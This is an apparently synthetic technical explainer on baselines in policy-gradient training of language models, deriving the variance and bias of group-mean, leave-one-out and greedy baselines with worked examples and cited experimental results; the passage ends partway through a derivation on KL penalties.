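# Variance and bias of leave-one-out, group-mean and greedy-rollout baselines

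## Policy gradients and what a baseline does

In reinforcement learning, a baseline is a value that the training algorithm subtracts from the reward before updating the model. To train a language model this way, developers have it respond to a prompt, and a checking program or a second model gives the response a single number, the reward. For a maths problem, the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The update then makes well-rewarded responses more probable. With a baseline, the update depends on how a response's reward compares with a standard for that prompt, usually an estimate of the model's average reward.

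For years the baseline came from a second neural network that learned to predict rewards. Many current methods instead compute it from other responses that the model generates for the same prompt. Such a baseline can make the update's direction wrong on average, or right on average but very noisy.

### The REINFORCE estimator

Write x for the prompt and y for a response. A language model builds y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probabilities of the tokens multiply to give π(y | x), the probability of the whole response. The distribution π is the policy. If R(y) is the reward, the expected reward for the prompt is

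J = Σ π(y | x) R(y),

where the sum runs over every possible response. Training should move the model's parameters θ along the gradient of J. Nobody can compute that sum directly, because there are far too many responses to list, and the reward is often a bare pass or fail with no gradient of its own. A short manipulation gets round both problems. R(y) does not depend on θ, so the gradient acts only on π. And since the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, we can replace ∇π with π ∇log π:

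∇J = Σ R ∇π = Σ π R ∇log π = E[R s].

Here s = ∇log π(y | x) is the score of the response, the direction in parameter space that raises its log-probability fastest. The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so we can estimate it by sampling. We draw K responses independently, multiply each one's reward by its score, and take the mean of the K products as an estimate of the true gradient, g = E[R s].

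Williams (1992) named this family of methods REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The acronym includes "Offset Reinforcement", the reward minus a baseline, so the baseline was part of the method from the start.

The estimate is noisy, especially for long responses. A model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single reward. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let Gains FADE* that the score of a response is a sum of thousands of token scores, most of which have nothing to do with the reward. Every token still gets the same weight. In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) give the example of a response that succeeds because of one correct step in the middle. The update reinforces the preamble and the filler as strongly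 as that step.

### Why subtracting a baseline is allowed

The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The gradient of their sum is therefore zero, which gives the zero-mean identity for the score:

E[s] = Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0.

In the Stanford lecture notes *Policy Gradient (REINFORCE)*, Ma derives the same identity, E[s] = 0, another way. Suppose every response earned a reward of 1. The expected reward would then be 1 for any parameters, so its gradient, E[R s], would be zero. Since R = 1, that gradient is also E[s], so E[s] = 0.

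Now subtract a baseline b from the reward. The difference R − b is the advantage, the weight that the response receives in the update. Its effect on the average is

E[(R − b) s] = E[R s] − E[b s] = g − E[b] E[s] = g.

The step from E[b s] to E[b] E[s] requires b to be independent of the judged response given the prompt. If it is, no value of b changes the expected gradient. Williams stated this condition and proved the result, including for episodes where many outputs share one reward at the end, as when a language model writes a long answer.

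The condition does not require the baseline b to be constant. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, note that b may be random and may depend on the prompt and on the other responses in the group, since the sampler draws those independently of the response being judged. But b may not depend on the judged response itself, so a baseline that includes that response's own reward breaks the condition and shrinks the expected gradient somewhat.

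Ma gives an example of how a baseline can reduce variance. Suppose the reward is 1,001 or 998 with equal probability, and the corresponding scores are z and −z. Without a baseline, the two possible gradient estimates are 1,001z and −998z, which are large and point in opposite directions, though their average is only 1.5z. Subtracting 1,000 from each reward changes the estimates to z and 2z. The average is still 1.5z, and both estimates now point in the right direction.

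The idea of a baseline is older than REINFORCE. In his 1984 thesis, Richard Sutton compared each reward with a running estimate of recent rewards and called this reinforcement comparison. Williams found that it could greatly speed up learning in experiments, but acknowledged that his theorem gave no basis for choosing among baselines, since it applies equally to all of them. Peter Dayan (1990) looked for the baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate, which in general is not the mean reward.

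### Baselines without a value model

The network that predicts rewards is called a value model or critic. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm in early work on training language models from human feedback, trains one alongside the policy. Mishra and colleagues say this doubles memory and compute. According to Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, open-source developers largely gave up critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did well without one. The developers said they wanted to save memory, simplify their code and avoid unreliable value estimates.

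Three baselines can take the critic's place. For a group of K responses to one prompt, they are:

- **Group-mean baseline:** the average reward of all K responses, including the one under judgement. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses it.
- **Leave-one-out baseline:** the average reward of the other K − 1 responses.
- **Greedy baseline:** the reward of one extra response, built by always taking the most probable next token, as in the method ReMax.

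The leave-one-out and greedy baselines meet the independence condition, but the group mean does not. Leave-one-out meets it because the other responses are separate draws, and the greedy baseline meets it because the prompt and the parameters determine the greedy response.

A critic can be worth keeping when samples are scarce, which is also when the noise of a substitute baseline matters most. Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally performed better when each update used few responses, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. On short maths problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO matched the PPO variant that relied least on its critic once updates used 256 responses. On longer and more complex tasks, GRPO needed larger batches to catch up.

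### Bias, variance and the cost of noise

Call the estimate ĝ. Its bias is the difference between its average and the true gradient, E[ĝ] − g. Its variance is the expected squared distance from its own average, E‖ĝ − E[ĝ]‖², which equals the sum of the variances of the individual parameters' entries. The two add up to the total error:

E‖ĝ − g‖² = ‖bias‖² + variance.

Averaging more independent samples reduces the variance in proportion to their number. It does nothing to the bias.

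These quantities depend on the length of the gradient, and length is often beside the point. Optimizers such as AdamW rescale the gradient before applying it, so a factor of two in front of ĝ makes little difference to the update. The signal-to-noise ratio removes that dependence:

SNR = ‖E[ĝ]‖² / variance.

Doubling ĝ multiplies the numerator and denominator by four, so the ratio doesn't change. Wei and colleagues call the inverse of this ratio for a single sample the noise scale. They also show that, for an unbiased estimator, the expected cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is approximately 1/√(1 + 1/SNR). This is 0.71 at an SNR of 1 and about 0.1 at an SNR of 0.01, where a typical update is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient.

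Noise costs training steps because the trainer has to take smaller steps to survive it. A bound in *h1* (2025), a paper on training models for long chains of reasoning, makes this precise. Assume the estimate is unbiased and the gradient of J changes no faster than a constant L allows. Then one update with learning rate η improves the expected reward on average by at least

η ‖g‖² (1 − (Lη/2)(1 + 1/SNR)).

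The first factor is the gain from moving uphill. The bracket is the penalty for overshooting, and noise increases it. Choosing the η that maximises the bound gives a gain of SNR/(1 + SNR) times the gain without noise, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. An SNR of 1 therefore halves the guaranteed progress per step, and an SNR of 0.1 cuts it to one eleventh. The bound is a worst case, so actual progress can be better. But according to *Drowning in Routine* (2026), Roberts and Tedrake found in 2008 that SNR tracked learning performance in experiments with a fixed evaluation budget.

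Experiments on large language models provide similar evidence. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO, drawing eight responses per prompt. They doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts, which should halve the variance, and raised the learning rate by a factor of √2. The run then needed between 0.50 and 0.67 times as many updates to reach the same score. With the old learning rate it needed 0.75 to 0.83 times as many, so getting most of the benefit requires larger steps. They also measured the length of the gradient, which noise increases. As the batch grew from 64 to 1,024 prompts, this length fell almost as fast as it would if the gradient were pure noise, which suggests that noise dominated these updates even with thousands of responses in each. Beyond that, the benefit of larger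 batches diminished.

A better baseline lowers the variance of the gradient estimate using mostly responses already in the batch, whereas doubling the batch size to lower it requires twice as many responses.

### A two-response example

A policy with only two possible responses is small enough to solve by hand. One response is correct and earns reward 1, the other is wrong and earns 0. The policy has two parameters, one per response, and a softmax turns them into probabilities: p = exp(θ₁) / (exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂)) for the correct response and 1 − p for the wrong one. Differentiating the logarithms gives the scores:

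- correct response: s = (1 − p)(1, −1)
- wrong response: s = −p(1, −1)

Their average is p(1 − p)(1, −1) − (1 − p)p(1, −1) = 0, as the zero-mean identity requires. Only the correct response has a reward, so the true gradient is g = p(1 − p)(1, −1).

In this example, p = 0.9, and we draw one response and update with a learning rate of 1. The true gradient is 0.09(1, −1). The table compares no baseline with a baseline of 0.9, which is the true mean reward.

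| Response drawn | Probability | Update, no baseline | New p | Update, b = 0.9 | New p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.10(1, −1) | 0.917 | 0.01(1, −1) | 0.902 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.81(1, −1) | 0.978 |
| Average | | 0.09(1, −1) | 0.915 | 0.09(1, −1) | 0.909 |

Both estimators average to the true gradient. With the baseline, though, nearly all of the learning comes from the one draw in ten that fails. This raises the variance from 0.0018 to 0.1152 and lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 9 to about 0.14. The noise reduces the improvement even in a single step, which raises the average success rate by 0.9 percentage points with the baseline and 1.5 without it.

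This may be surprising, since a baseline is meant to reduce variance. It happens because the wrong response has a score nine times as long as the correct one. The wrong response's reward of 0 would keep that long score out of the gradient estimate, but subtracting the baseline gives it a nonzero weight. Decugis and colleagues note that the mean reward is the best baseline when successes and failures move the model about equally, which is not the case here.

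Omitting the baseline is also safe here only because of where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 100 to both rewards doesn't change which response is better, but it raises the variance without a baseline from 0.0018 to about 1,800. With the baseline at the new mean of 100.9, the variance stays at 0.1152.

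## How the value of the baseline changes the variance

All baselines that meet the independence condition give the same expected gradient, so we usually choose among them by variance. For a single response and a fixed baseline b, we can calculate this variance exactly.

### The variance is a parabola

With one response, the gradient estimate is (R − b)s. Its variance is its expected squared length minus the squared length of its average:

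V(b) = E[(R − b)²‖s‖²] − ‖g‖².

The last term doesn't involve b. Expanding the square gives

V(b) = E[R²‖s‖²] − 2b E[R‖s‖²] + b² E‖s‖² − ‖g‖².

As a function of b this is a parabola that opens upwards. Setting its derivative to zero gives the lowest point:

b* = E[R‖s‖²] / E‖s‖².

So b* is an average of the rewards, with each response weighted by the squared length of its score. A response with a longer score moves the parameters more, so its advantage has more effect on the noise. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, credit this result to Weaver and Tao (2001) and to Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004).

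It helps to rewrite the parabola around its lowest point:

V(b) = V(b*) + E‖s‖² (b − b*)².

The extra variance depends only on the distance between b and b*, so a baseline that is too high adds as much variance as one that is too low by the same amount. Training without a baseline means b = 0, so a baseline reduces the variance only if it is closer to b* than zero is.

The added variance grows with the square of the baseline's distance from its optimal value, so omitting the baseline can add a lot of variance when rewards lie far from zero. In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) used plain REINFORCE, which has no baseline, to train OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The reward model's scores were several units from zero. Training failed to improve the reward, which they attributed to high gradient variance.

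### When the mean reward is the best baseline

The best baseline differs from the mean reward by a covariance:

b* = μ + Cov(R, ‖s‖²) / E‖s‖².

The expected reward is the variance-minimising baseline only when the reward and the squared score length are uncorrelated. Papers on language models often omit this condition. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) and Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMR1*, give the expected reward as the variance-minimising baseline without qualification. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds "under suitable conditions", and *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) claims only that the variance is almost the lowest possible.

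If the squared score length is independent of the reward, the expectation splits into two factors:

V(b) = E‖s‖² (σ² + (μ − b)²) − ‖g‖².

In language models the last term, ‖g‖², is tiny by comparison. Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model and measured gradient noise more than 13,000 times as large as the squared signal. Without ‖g‖², the variance is proportional to σ² + (μ − b)². The first term is the spread of the rewards themselves, which no fixed baseline can remove. The second comes from the gap between the baseline b and the mean reward μ.

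For rewards of 0 or 1, σ² is p(1 − p). Under this rule, the variance is proportional to p without a baseline and to p(1 − p) with the mean as baseline, so using the mean multiplies the variance by 1 − p. This removes 90% of the variance on an easy prompt with p = 0.9, but only 10% on a hard one with p = 0.1, because the mean is close to zero there.

### The two-response example

The two-response example breaks the independence assumption as badly as possible. The squared score length is 2(1 − p)² for the correct response and 2p² for the wrong one. Averaging gives E‖s‖² = 2p(1 − p) and E[R‖s‖²] = 2p(1 − p)², so b* = 1 − p. The parabola becomes

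V(b) = 2p(1 − p)(b − (1 − p))².

This gives 2p(1 − p)³ with no baseline, 2p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)² with the mean, and zero with b*.

| Success rate p | No baseline | b = μ | b = b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1458 | 0.1152 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1250 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.0018 | 0.1152 | 0 |

At p = 0.9 the best baseline is 0.1. A baseline of zero is off by 0.1 and the mean is off by 0.8, eight times as much, so using the mean gives 64 times the variance. In this example, the mean gives lower variance than using no baseline only when p is below 2/3.

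The zeros in the last column mean that a single draw gives the exact gradient. With b = 0.1, the correct response has an advantage of 0.9 and a score of 0.1(1, −1). The wrong response has an advantage of −0.1 and a score of −0.9(1, −1). In both cases, the advantage times the score is 0.09(1, −1), which is the true gradient.

A single number b can make the two estimates equal only because there are two possible responses. Scores average to zero, so the two scores must point in opposite directions, and the rarer response must have the longer score. The reward then determines both the direction and the length of the score.

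A language model has an enormous number of possible responses, each of them rare. To see what that changes, replace the correct response with ten correct ones of probability 0.09 each, and the wrong response with ten wrong ones of probability 0.01 each. The success rate is still 0.9. In a softmax policy with one parameter per response, the squared score length of response y is

1 − 2π(y) + Σπ²,

where the sum runs over all responses. This comes to 0.902 for each correct response and 1.062 for each wrong one, so the lengths are now nearly equal. The best baseline rises from 0.1 to 0.884, close to the mean of 0.9. The variance is 0.810 without a baseline, 0.0925 with the mean and 0.0923 with b*. Dividing the same success rate among more responses has turned the mean from a poor baseline into a nearly perfect one.

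### Score length in language models

Responses in a real model share parameters, so that formula for score length no longer applies. Han and Hu argue that the mean may be far from the best baseline in language models because longer responses have longer score vectors and response length correlates with reward, but they do not measure the effect.

For rewards of 0 or 1 we can calculate how strong the link would have to be. Let k be the average squared score length of correct responses divided by that of wrong responses. Putting μ and b* into the parabola and neglecting ‖g‖², the variance with the mean is

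1 + p(1 − p)(k − 1)²/k

times the variance with b*. If correct responses have twice the squared score length of wrong ones, or half of it, the mean costs at most 12.5% extra variance. With a factor of four it costs at most 56%. The factor would have to be almost six before the mean could double the variance. (In the two-response example at p = 0.9, the factor is 81.)

The link between the length of a response and the size of its score is also in doubt. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated squared score lengths from the model's token probabilities, applying the softmax formula above to each token and adding up the results over the response. A token that the model was almost certain to choose adds almost nothing to this total, so a long response made up mostly of such tokens can have a smaller total than a short response made up of less certain ones. Responses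 of equal length had widely different totals, and within a group the longer responses had lower totals, the opposite of what Han and Hu assume. However, the totals are only a proxy, because they ignore interactions between tokens and rely on the assumption that gradients keep the same relative size all the way back through the network.

### Methods that estimate the best baseline

Computing b* directly takes a lot of computation because it requires the gradient length of every response. OPO, the method of Hao and colleagues, uses the number of tokens instead. If the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and similar in size, the squared gradient length is proportional to the number of tokens, and b* becomes an average of the rewards weighted by response length.

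In a comparison on competition maths with eight responses per prompt, OPO scored 95.3% on single attempts at MATH-500, against 95.1% for GRPO. It scored 68.5% against 68.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and 50.0% against 50.2% on the 2025 exam. The gains were larger when the model had 16 attempts at each problem, with OPO scoring 84.0% against 83.3% on AIME 2024 and 85.3% against 81.3% on AIME 2025. These differences may not come from the baseline, because GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation and OPO does not.

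Li and colleagues tested more alternatives in *The Optimal Token Baseline*. They estimated b* with their token-probability proxy, and they also developed a separate baseline for each token, which weights each response's reward by the proxy total up to that token. The table gives the highest score (%) that each method reached while training Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Baseline | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
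|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24.4 | 29.0 | 74.5 | 90.6 |
| Group mean (GRPO) | 25.3 | 31.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| Length-weighted (OPO) | 27.3 | 35.3 | 84.5 | 93.3 |
| Estimated b* | 30.1 | 33.1 | 80.6 | 90.8 |
| Per-token baseline | 30.3 | 37.3 | 85.1 | 93.4 |

The estimated b* beat leave-one-out by four to six points on three benchmarks and by 0.2 on the fourth. But OPO beat the estimated b* on three of the four, even though the same experiments suggest that response length is a poor guide to the norm of the score. Peak benchmark results are also weak evidence of stability. In a separate comparison, runs that weighted by response length collapsed early, when the gradient suddenly grew and performance fell. Runs with the estimated b* collapsed later. Runs with the per-token baseline stayed stable and performed about as well with four responses per prompt as with 32. Using four instead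 of 32 cut the number of generated tokens by about two thirds.

Huang and colleagues computed the actual gradient lengths. Their baseline averages the other responses' rewards, weighting each by its squared score length. Its noise-to-signal ratio was 13,400, compared with 16,700 for ordinary leave-one-out and 14,300 for GRPO. The 20% reduction relative to leave-one-out is about what the formula above gives for k = 2.6 at p = 0.5. However, each ratio comes from a separate training run, so the models differed as well as the baselines.

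Accuracy was also higher with the weighted baseline, at 85.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 83.9% for leave-one-out and 85.6% for GRPO. On AMC 2023 it was 55.0%, compared with 47.5% for leave-one-out, a difference of three problems out of 40. These gains are consistent with b* being somewhat, but not dramatically, better than the mean.

### Baselines with equal variance can train differently

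Ranking baselines by variance ignores how each update changes which responses the model will sample next. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Beyond variance reduction* that this effect can matter more than the variance.

Their experiments compare the baselines b* + ε and b* − ε, which give the same expected gradient and, because the parabola is symmetric, the same variance. The two baselines still perform differently, so those two quantities don't fully determine how well training goes. With a low baseline, nearly every response has a positive advantage, so whatever the model samples becomes more probable, good or bad. The policy can then settle on a mediocre response before it has tried a better one. With a high baseline, most sampled responses become less probable, so the model keeps trying others.

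They proved their main results for the natural policy gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix E[ssᵀ]. For a softmax policy, this divides the advantage of the sampled response by that response's probability, so rare responses cause very large updates.

In the two-response test problem, a policy trained with a constant baseline below zero has a positive probability of choosing the wrong response forever. In simulations with b = −1, between 5% and 22% of runs got stuck this way, and larger steps made it more likely. Any constant baseline strictly between 0 and 1 avoids the problem, because drawing either response then raises the probability of the correct one.

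With three possible responses instead of two, even the minimum-variance baseline b* can lead the policy to settle permanently on a suboptimal response. Chung and colleagues used rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and started the policy with less than 1% probability on the best response. In this setting, b* can fall below 0.7, and drawing the second-best response then makes that response more probable. They proved that, with positive probability, the policy settles on it permanently. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 has higher variance but always leads the policy to the best response, because every draw either raises the probability of the best response or lowers the probability of one of the others.

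The same pattern appeared in a grid of four rooms where the most valuable goal was in the farthest room. With the baseline b* − 1, the agent ended up reaching no goal. With higher baselines, it earned more reward but did not fully converge to the best route.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) makes a related argument for the mean. Under the natural gradient, the variance grows without limit as the policy becomes nearly deterministic, whether the baseline is the mean or there is none. Yet when all rewards are positive, training without a baseline can fail permanently, while training with the true mean reaches the best response with probability 1.

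If the policy draws the same inferior response t times in a row without a baseline, that response's parameter grows in proportion to t. The probability of drawing anything else then shrinks exponentially, so fast that the policy may never draw another response. With the mean reward as baseline, the advantage shrinks as the response comes to dominate, because the mean approaches that response's own reward. The parameter then grows only like log t, and the probability of drawing something else falls no faster than 1/t, which is slow enough to guarantee that the policy eventually draws another response.

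The policy can take a long time to escape a suboptimal response. In one simulation with 20 possible responses and very noisy rewards, the policy started with 88% of its probability on a response worth 0.95, when the best was worth 0.97. It took about eight million updates to escape.

Variance still matters, because these results depend heavily on the natural gradient, whose updates can be arbitrarily large. With the ordinary policy gradient, the variance in the two-response example stays bounded, and Chung and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the correct response. But they also found that a negative baseline could leave the policy near the wrong response for a long time. Language-model training usually uses neither method exactly, because optimizers such as AdamW rescale the updates.

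The objection is also compatible with the bounds that link variance to progress, such as the one in *h1*. Huang and colleagues extend that kind of bound over a whole training run and show that the gradient becomes small on average, but a small gradient does not imply a good policy. In the two-response example, the gradient is p(1 − p)(1, −1), which is zero at both p = 0 and p = 1. Lower variance helps the model improve more reliably from its current policy, while the level of the baseline affects whether it keeps sampling the alternatives it needs to find.

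For the baselines compared here, the objection is mainly a reason not to omit the baseline or put much effort into estimating b*. As training succeeds, good responses become probable and their scores become shorter, so reward and squared score length tend to become negatively correlated. The mean then lies above b*, which favours exploration. In the three-response problem, all 15 plotted runs with the mean as baseline approached the best response, while some runs with b* did not.

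The group mean and leave-one-out baselines both estimate μ, so this argument gives little reason to prefer one over the other. It matters more for the greedy baseline, which can lie well above or below μ. Mei and colleagues assume that the true mean is known and leave open what happens when the baseline is an estimate.

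## What happens when a sample's own reward enters the baseline

The trainer has to estimate the true mean reward μ. The group mean is one estimate, but it includes the reward of the response being judged, which makes the expected gradient too small in magnitude.

### The size of the bias

Write R̄ for the group mean. The gradient estimate for one prompt is

ĝ = (1/K) Σ (R_i − R̄) s_i.

The reward part has the right average, E[R_i s_i] = g. To see what the baseline part does, split the group mean into the response's own share and everyone else's:

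R̄ = R_i/K + (1/K) Σ_{j≠i} R_j.

The sampler draws response j independently of response i, so E[R_j s_i] = μ E[s_i] = 0, and the other responses' rewards drop out. The response's own reward does not drop out, because R_i and s_i come from the same response. It contributes E[R_i s_i]/K = g/K. Subtracting the baseline therefore removes one K-th of the gradient:

E[(R_i − R̄) s_i] = g − g/K = (1 − 1/K) g.

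A high reward raises the average that the response is compared with, and a low reward lowers it, so in both cases the response's advantage comes out too close to zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook on this kind of training, compares this to a student's own score counting towards the grading curve.

### The same direction on every draw

The group mean and the leave-one-out baseline are more closely related than their averages suggest. The mean of the other K − 1 rewards is b_i = (K R̄ − R_i)/(K − 1). Subtracting this from R_i gives

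R_i − b_i = ((K − 1)R_i − K R̄ + R_i)/(K − 1) = K/(K − 1) · (R_i − R̄).

Each leave-one-out advantage is K/(K − 1) times the group-mean advantage, where K is the number of responses in the group. With four responses and rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the group-mean advantages are 0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. The leave-one-out advantages are 1 and −1/3, which are 4/3 times the group-mean values.

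The factor 1 − 1/K is the same for every response in the group, so it can be taken out of the sum. For any set of responses, the group-mean update for that prompt therefore points in the same direction as the leave-one-out update and is 1 − 1/K times as long.

| K | Length relative to leave-one-out, 1 − 1/K | Factor that restores it, K/(K − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.333 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 1.143 |
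| 16 | 0.9375 | 1.067 |

Han and Hu connect this to the standard correction for sample covariance. The score has mean zero, so the true gradient E[R s] is the covariance between the reward and the score. The leave-one-out estimate is the sample covariance with divisor K − 1, and the group-mean estimate is the same sum divided by K.

### Whether the learning rate absorbs the factor

The best-known method that uses R_i − R̄ as the advantage, without rescaling it, is Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and each response's loss by the response's length. Dr. GRPO drops both divisions. The paper calls the result unbiased, although its derivation requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the response. An appendix gives the K/(K − 1) identity and argues that the learning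 rate can absorb the factor. Han and Hu make the same argument, and *Le Critique* (2026) calls the bias "not too problematic" because the two advantages differ only by a constant factor.

For plain gradient ascent with the same K for every prompt and no other terms in the objective, an update with the group mean and learning rate η is identical to a leave-one-out update with learning rate (1 − 1/K)η. At K = 2, someone who switches from the group mean to leave-one-out gets the same run by halving the learning rate.

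With Adam and similar optimizers, multiplying every gradient by a constant requires almost no change to the learning rate. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. If every gradient shrinks by a quarter, so do both of these quantities, and the update stays the same. Halving the learning rate after switching to leave-one-out would therefore halve the steps rather than compensate for the larger gradient. The cancellation isn't exact, because Adam adds a small constant to the denominator, which matters when gradients are tiny. Many trainers also cap the length of the gradient before passing it to Adam, and the longer leave-one-out gradient reaches that cap more often.

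Some methods cancel the factor before the optimizer does. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to find small details in very large photos, divides all the advantages in a batch by their root mean square. This removes any factor they all share, and it changes the length of the step but not its direction.

Training should therefore work about equally well with either baseline when all groups are the same size, and the measurements are consistent with that. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compared leave-one-out with GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Both methods used eight attempts per task and the same settings. The table gives success rates (%) over three random seeds.

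| Model and task | Leave-one-out | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 69.7 ± 2.5 | 72.8 ± 3.6 |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 52.1 ± 6.7 | 56.8 ± 3.8 |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 75.5 ± 4.6 | 77.6 ± 5.2 |
| 7B, WebShop | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 66.1 ± 3.7 |

The biased baseline did slightly better all four times, but no gap is larger than the wider of the two spreads. The methods also differ in that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. *What Broke & Why* similarly advises, from experience, expecting leave-one-out to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind" at reasonable group sizes.

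Comparisons between group sizes are even weaker evidence about the bias. *RTPO* (2026) restarts an agent several times from the same point in a task and compares each continuation with the average of them all. Going from two continuations to three raises the factor from 1/2 to 2/3. On an airline customer-service benchmark, the success rate rose from 17.5% to 20.0%. But the share of advantages equal to zero also fell, from 89.6% to 82.7%, which gave the model more comparisons to learn from and could explain the gain even if the change in bias had no effect.

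### Unequal groups

When K differs between prompts, there is no common factor to absorb. The expected update is then proportional to the sum over prompts of

(1 − 1/K_x) g_x,

where K_x is the group size and g_x the true gradient for prompt x. Suppose a batch contains one group of 4 and one of 16. The factors are 0.75 and 0.9375, and 0.75/0.9375 = 0.8, so the smaller group counts for 20% less than it should relative to the larger one. With a group of 2 instead of 4, the shortfall is 47%. Each prompt still pushes in the right direction, but the total can point somewhere else. Neither a different learning rate nor Adam can correct that.

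Unequal groups arise naturally when a model works over several turns. *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write fast kernels, which are programs for graphics processors. The model writes a kernel, receives error messages and timings, and revises it. Each turn earns a reward, which is zero for an incorrect kernel and otherwise one plus the speedup, capped at three. A turn's return is the sum of its reward and all later ones, so an early draft gets credit for the revisions it makes possible.

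The trainer samples K dialogues for each task and compares returns turn by turn. Some dialogues end early or run out of space, so only N_t of the K remain valid at turn t. The baseline at that turn is the average return of those N_t dialogues, including the one under judgement. Liu and colleagues follow the same steps as above. The returns of the other dialogues drop out because of the zero-mean identity, the dialogue's own return leaves a share of 1/N_t, and the expected gradient for the turn is 1 − 1/N_t times the correct one. If 16 dialogues start and 4 reach the third turn, the third turn counts for 20% less than it should relative to the first. (The derivation treats N_t as fixed. If a dialogue's output at a turn decides whether it counts as valid at that turn, the selection adds a bias of its own.)

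Their remedy, TRLOO, uses a leave-one-out average at each turn. They tested it on an 8-billion-parameter model, with 16 dialogues per task and at most three turns, and measured how often the model wrote a correct kernel at least as fast as the reference program. TRLOO scored higher than GRPO at every turn. The TRLOO run was also more stable, and GRPO stopped improving after roughly 200 of the 300 training steps.

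This is the most direct test of the bias, but it's hard to attribute the whole gap to unequal group sizes. Liu and colleagues plot the comparison but don't report how many dialogues were still running at each turn. If nearly all 16 were, the factor was about 0.94 throughout and Adam would have cancelled it. Even a drop to four would change the turns' relative weights by only 20%, which seems too little to stall a run by itself. It's also unclear whether their GRPO run divided by the standard deviation, as GRPO usually does. Removing the bias didn't make training stable either, since the TRLOO runs still had high gradient norms until the trainer discarded samples whose probabilities differed too much between the training and generation software.

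Switching from the group mean to leave-one-out scales every advantage in a group by the same factor, which depends only on the group's size. If one of 16 attempts succeeds and earns a reward of 1, its advantage rises from 0.9375 to 1, while the advantage of each of the 15 failures goes from −0.0625 to −0.0667. Liu and colleagues also argue that leave-one-out helps on hard tasks because a rare success no longer lowers its own advantage, but the scaling favours rare successes only if they tend to occur in small groups.

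Which turns lose weight depends on how the trainer forms the groups. *SocialRL* (2026) analyses a version of GRPO for multi-turn conversation that pools the rewards from all turns of all dialogues into one mean. It proves that, ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the resulting error in the gradient shrinks in proportion to one over the number of dialogues. We can work out the error for each turn in a small case with four dialogues of three turns each and no discounting of later rewards. The pooled mean then covers twelve rewards. The first turn's advantage adds up three rewards and subtracts the mean three times, so it loses 3/12 of its gradient, while the last turn subtracts the mean once and loses 1/12. The three turns keep 0.75, 0.83 and 0.92 of their gradients, in order. Here the first turn counts for too little, whereas in the kernel-writing setup the last turn did.

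Feng and colleagues also have groups of very different sizes, though they repeat the argument that the learning rate absorbs the factor. That argument covers their comparisons between whole attempts, which always come in groups of eight. But their method also compares actions taken from the same situation, such as the same page of the shopping site, and those groups range from a single action to more than 50. Without division by the standard deviation, an action in a group of 2 gets half its leave-one-out advantage and one in a group of 50 gets 98%. An action alone in its group gets an advantage of zero, though its leave-one-out advantage is undefined.

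The imbalance was largest early in training on ALFWorld, when the agent often went in loops. At the tenth iteration, more than a fifth of the groups had ten or more members. By iteration 140, most had six to eight, and the factors for those sizes differ by only 5%. Leave-one-out would not fully remove the bias in these groups, because an attempt can visit the same situation twice, and the outcome of the second visit may depend on what the agent did on the first.

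### The weight of a KL penalty

Many trainers also penalise the model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from. They measure the drift by the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate, and multiply it by a weight β. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) writes the GRPO objective in the usual way, with this penalty as a separate term outside the advantage. The group mean shrinks the reward part of the gradient and leaves the penalty alone:

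(1 − 1/K) g − β ∇KL = (1 − 1/K) [g − (βK/(K − 1)) ∇KL].

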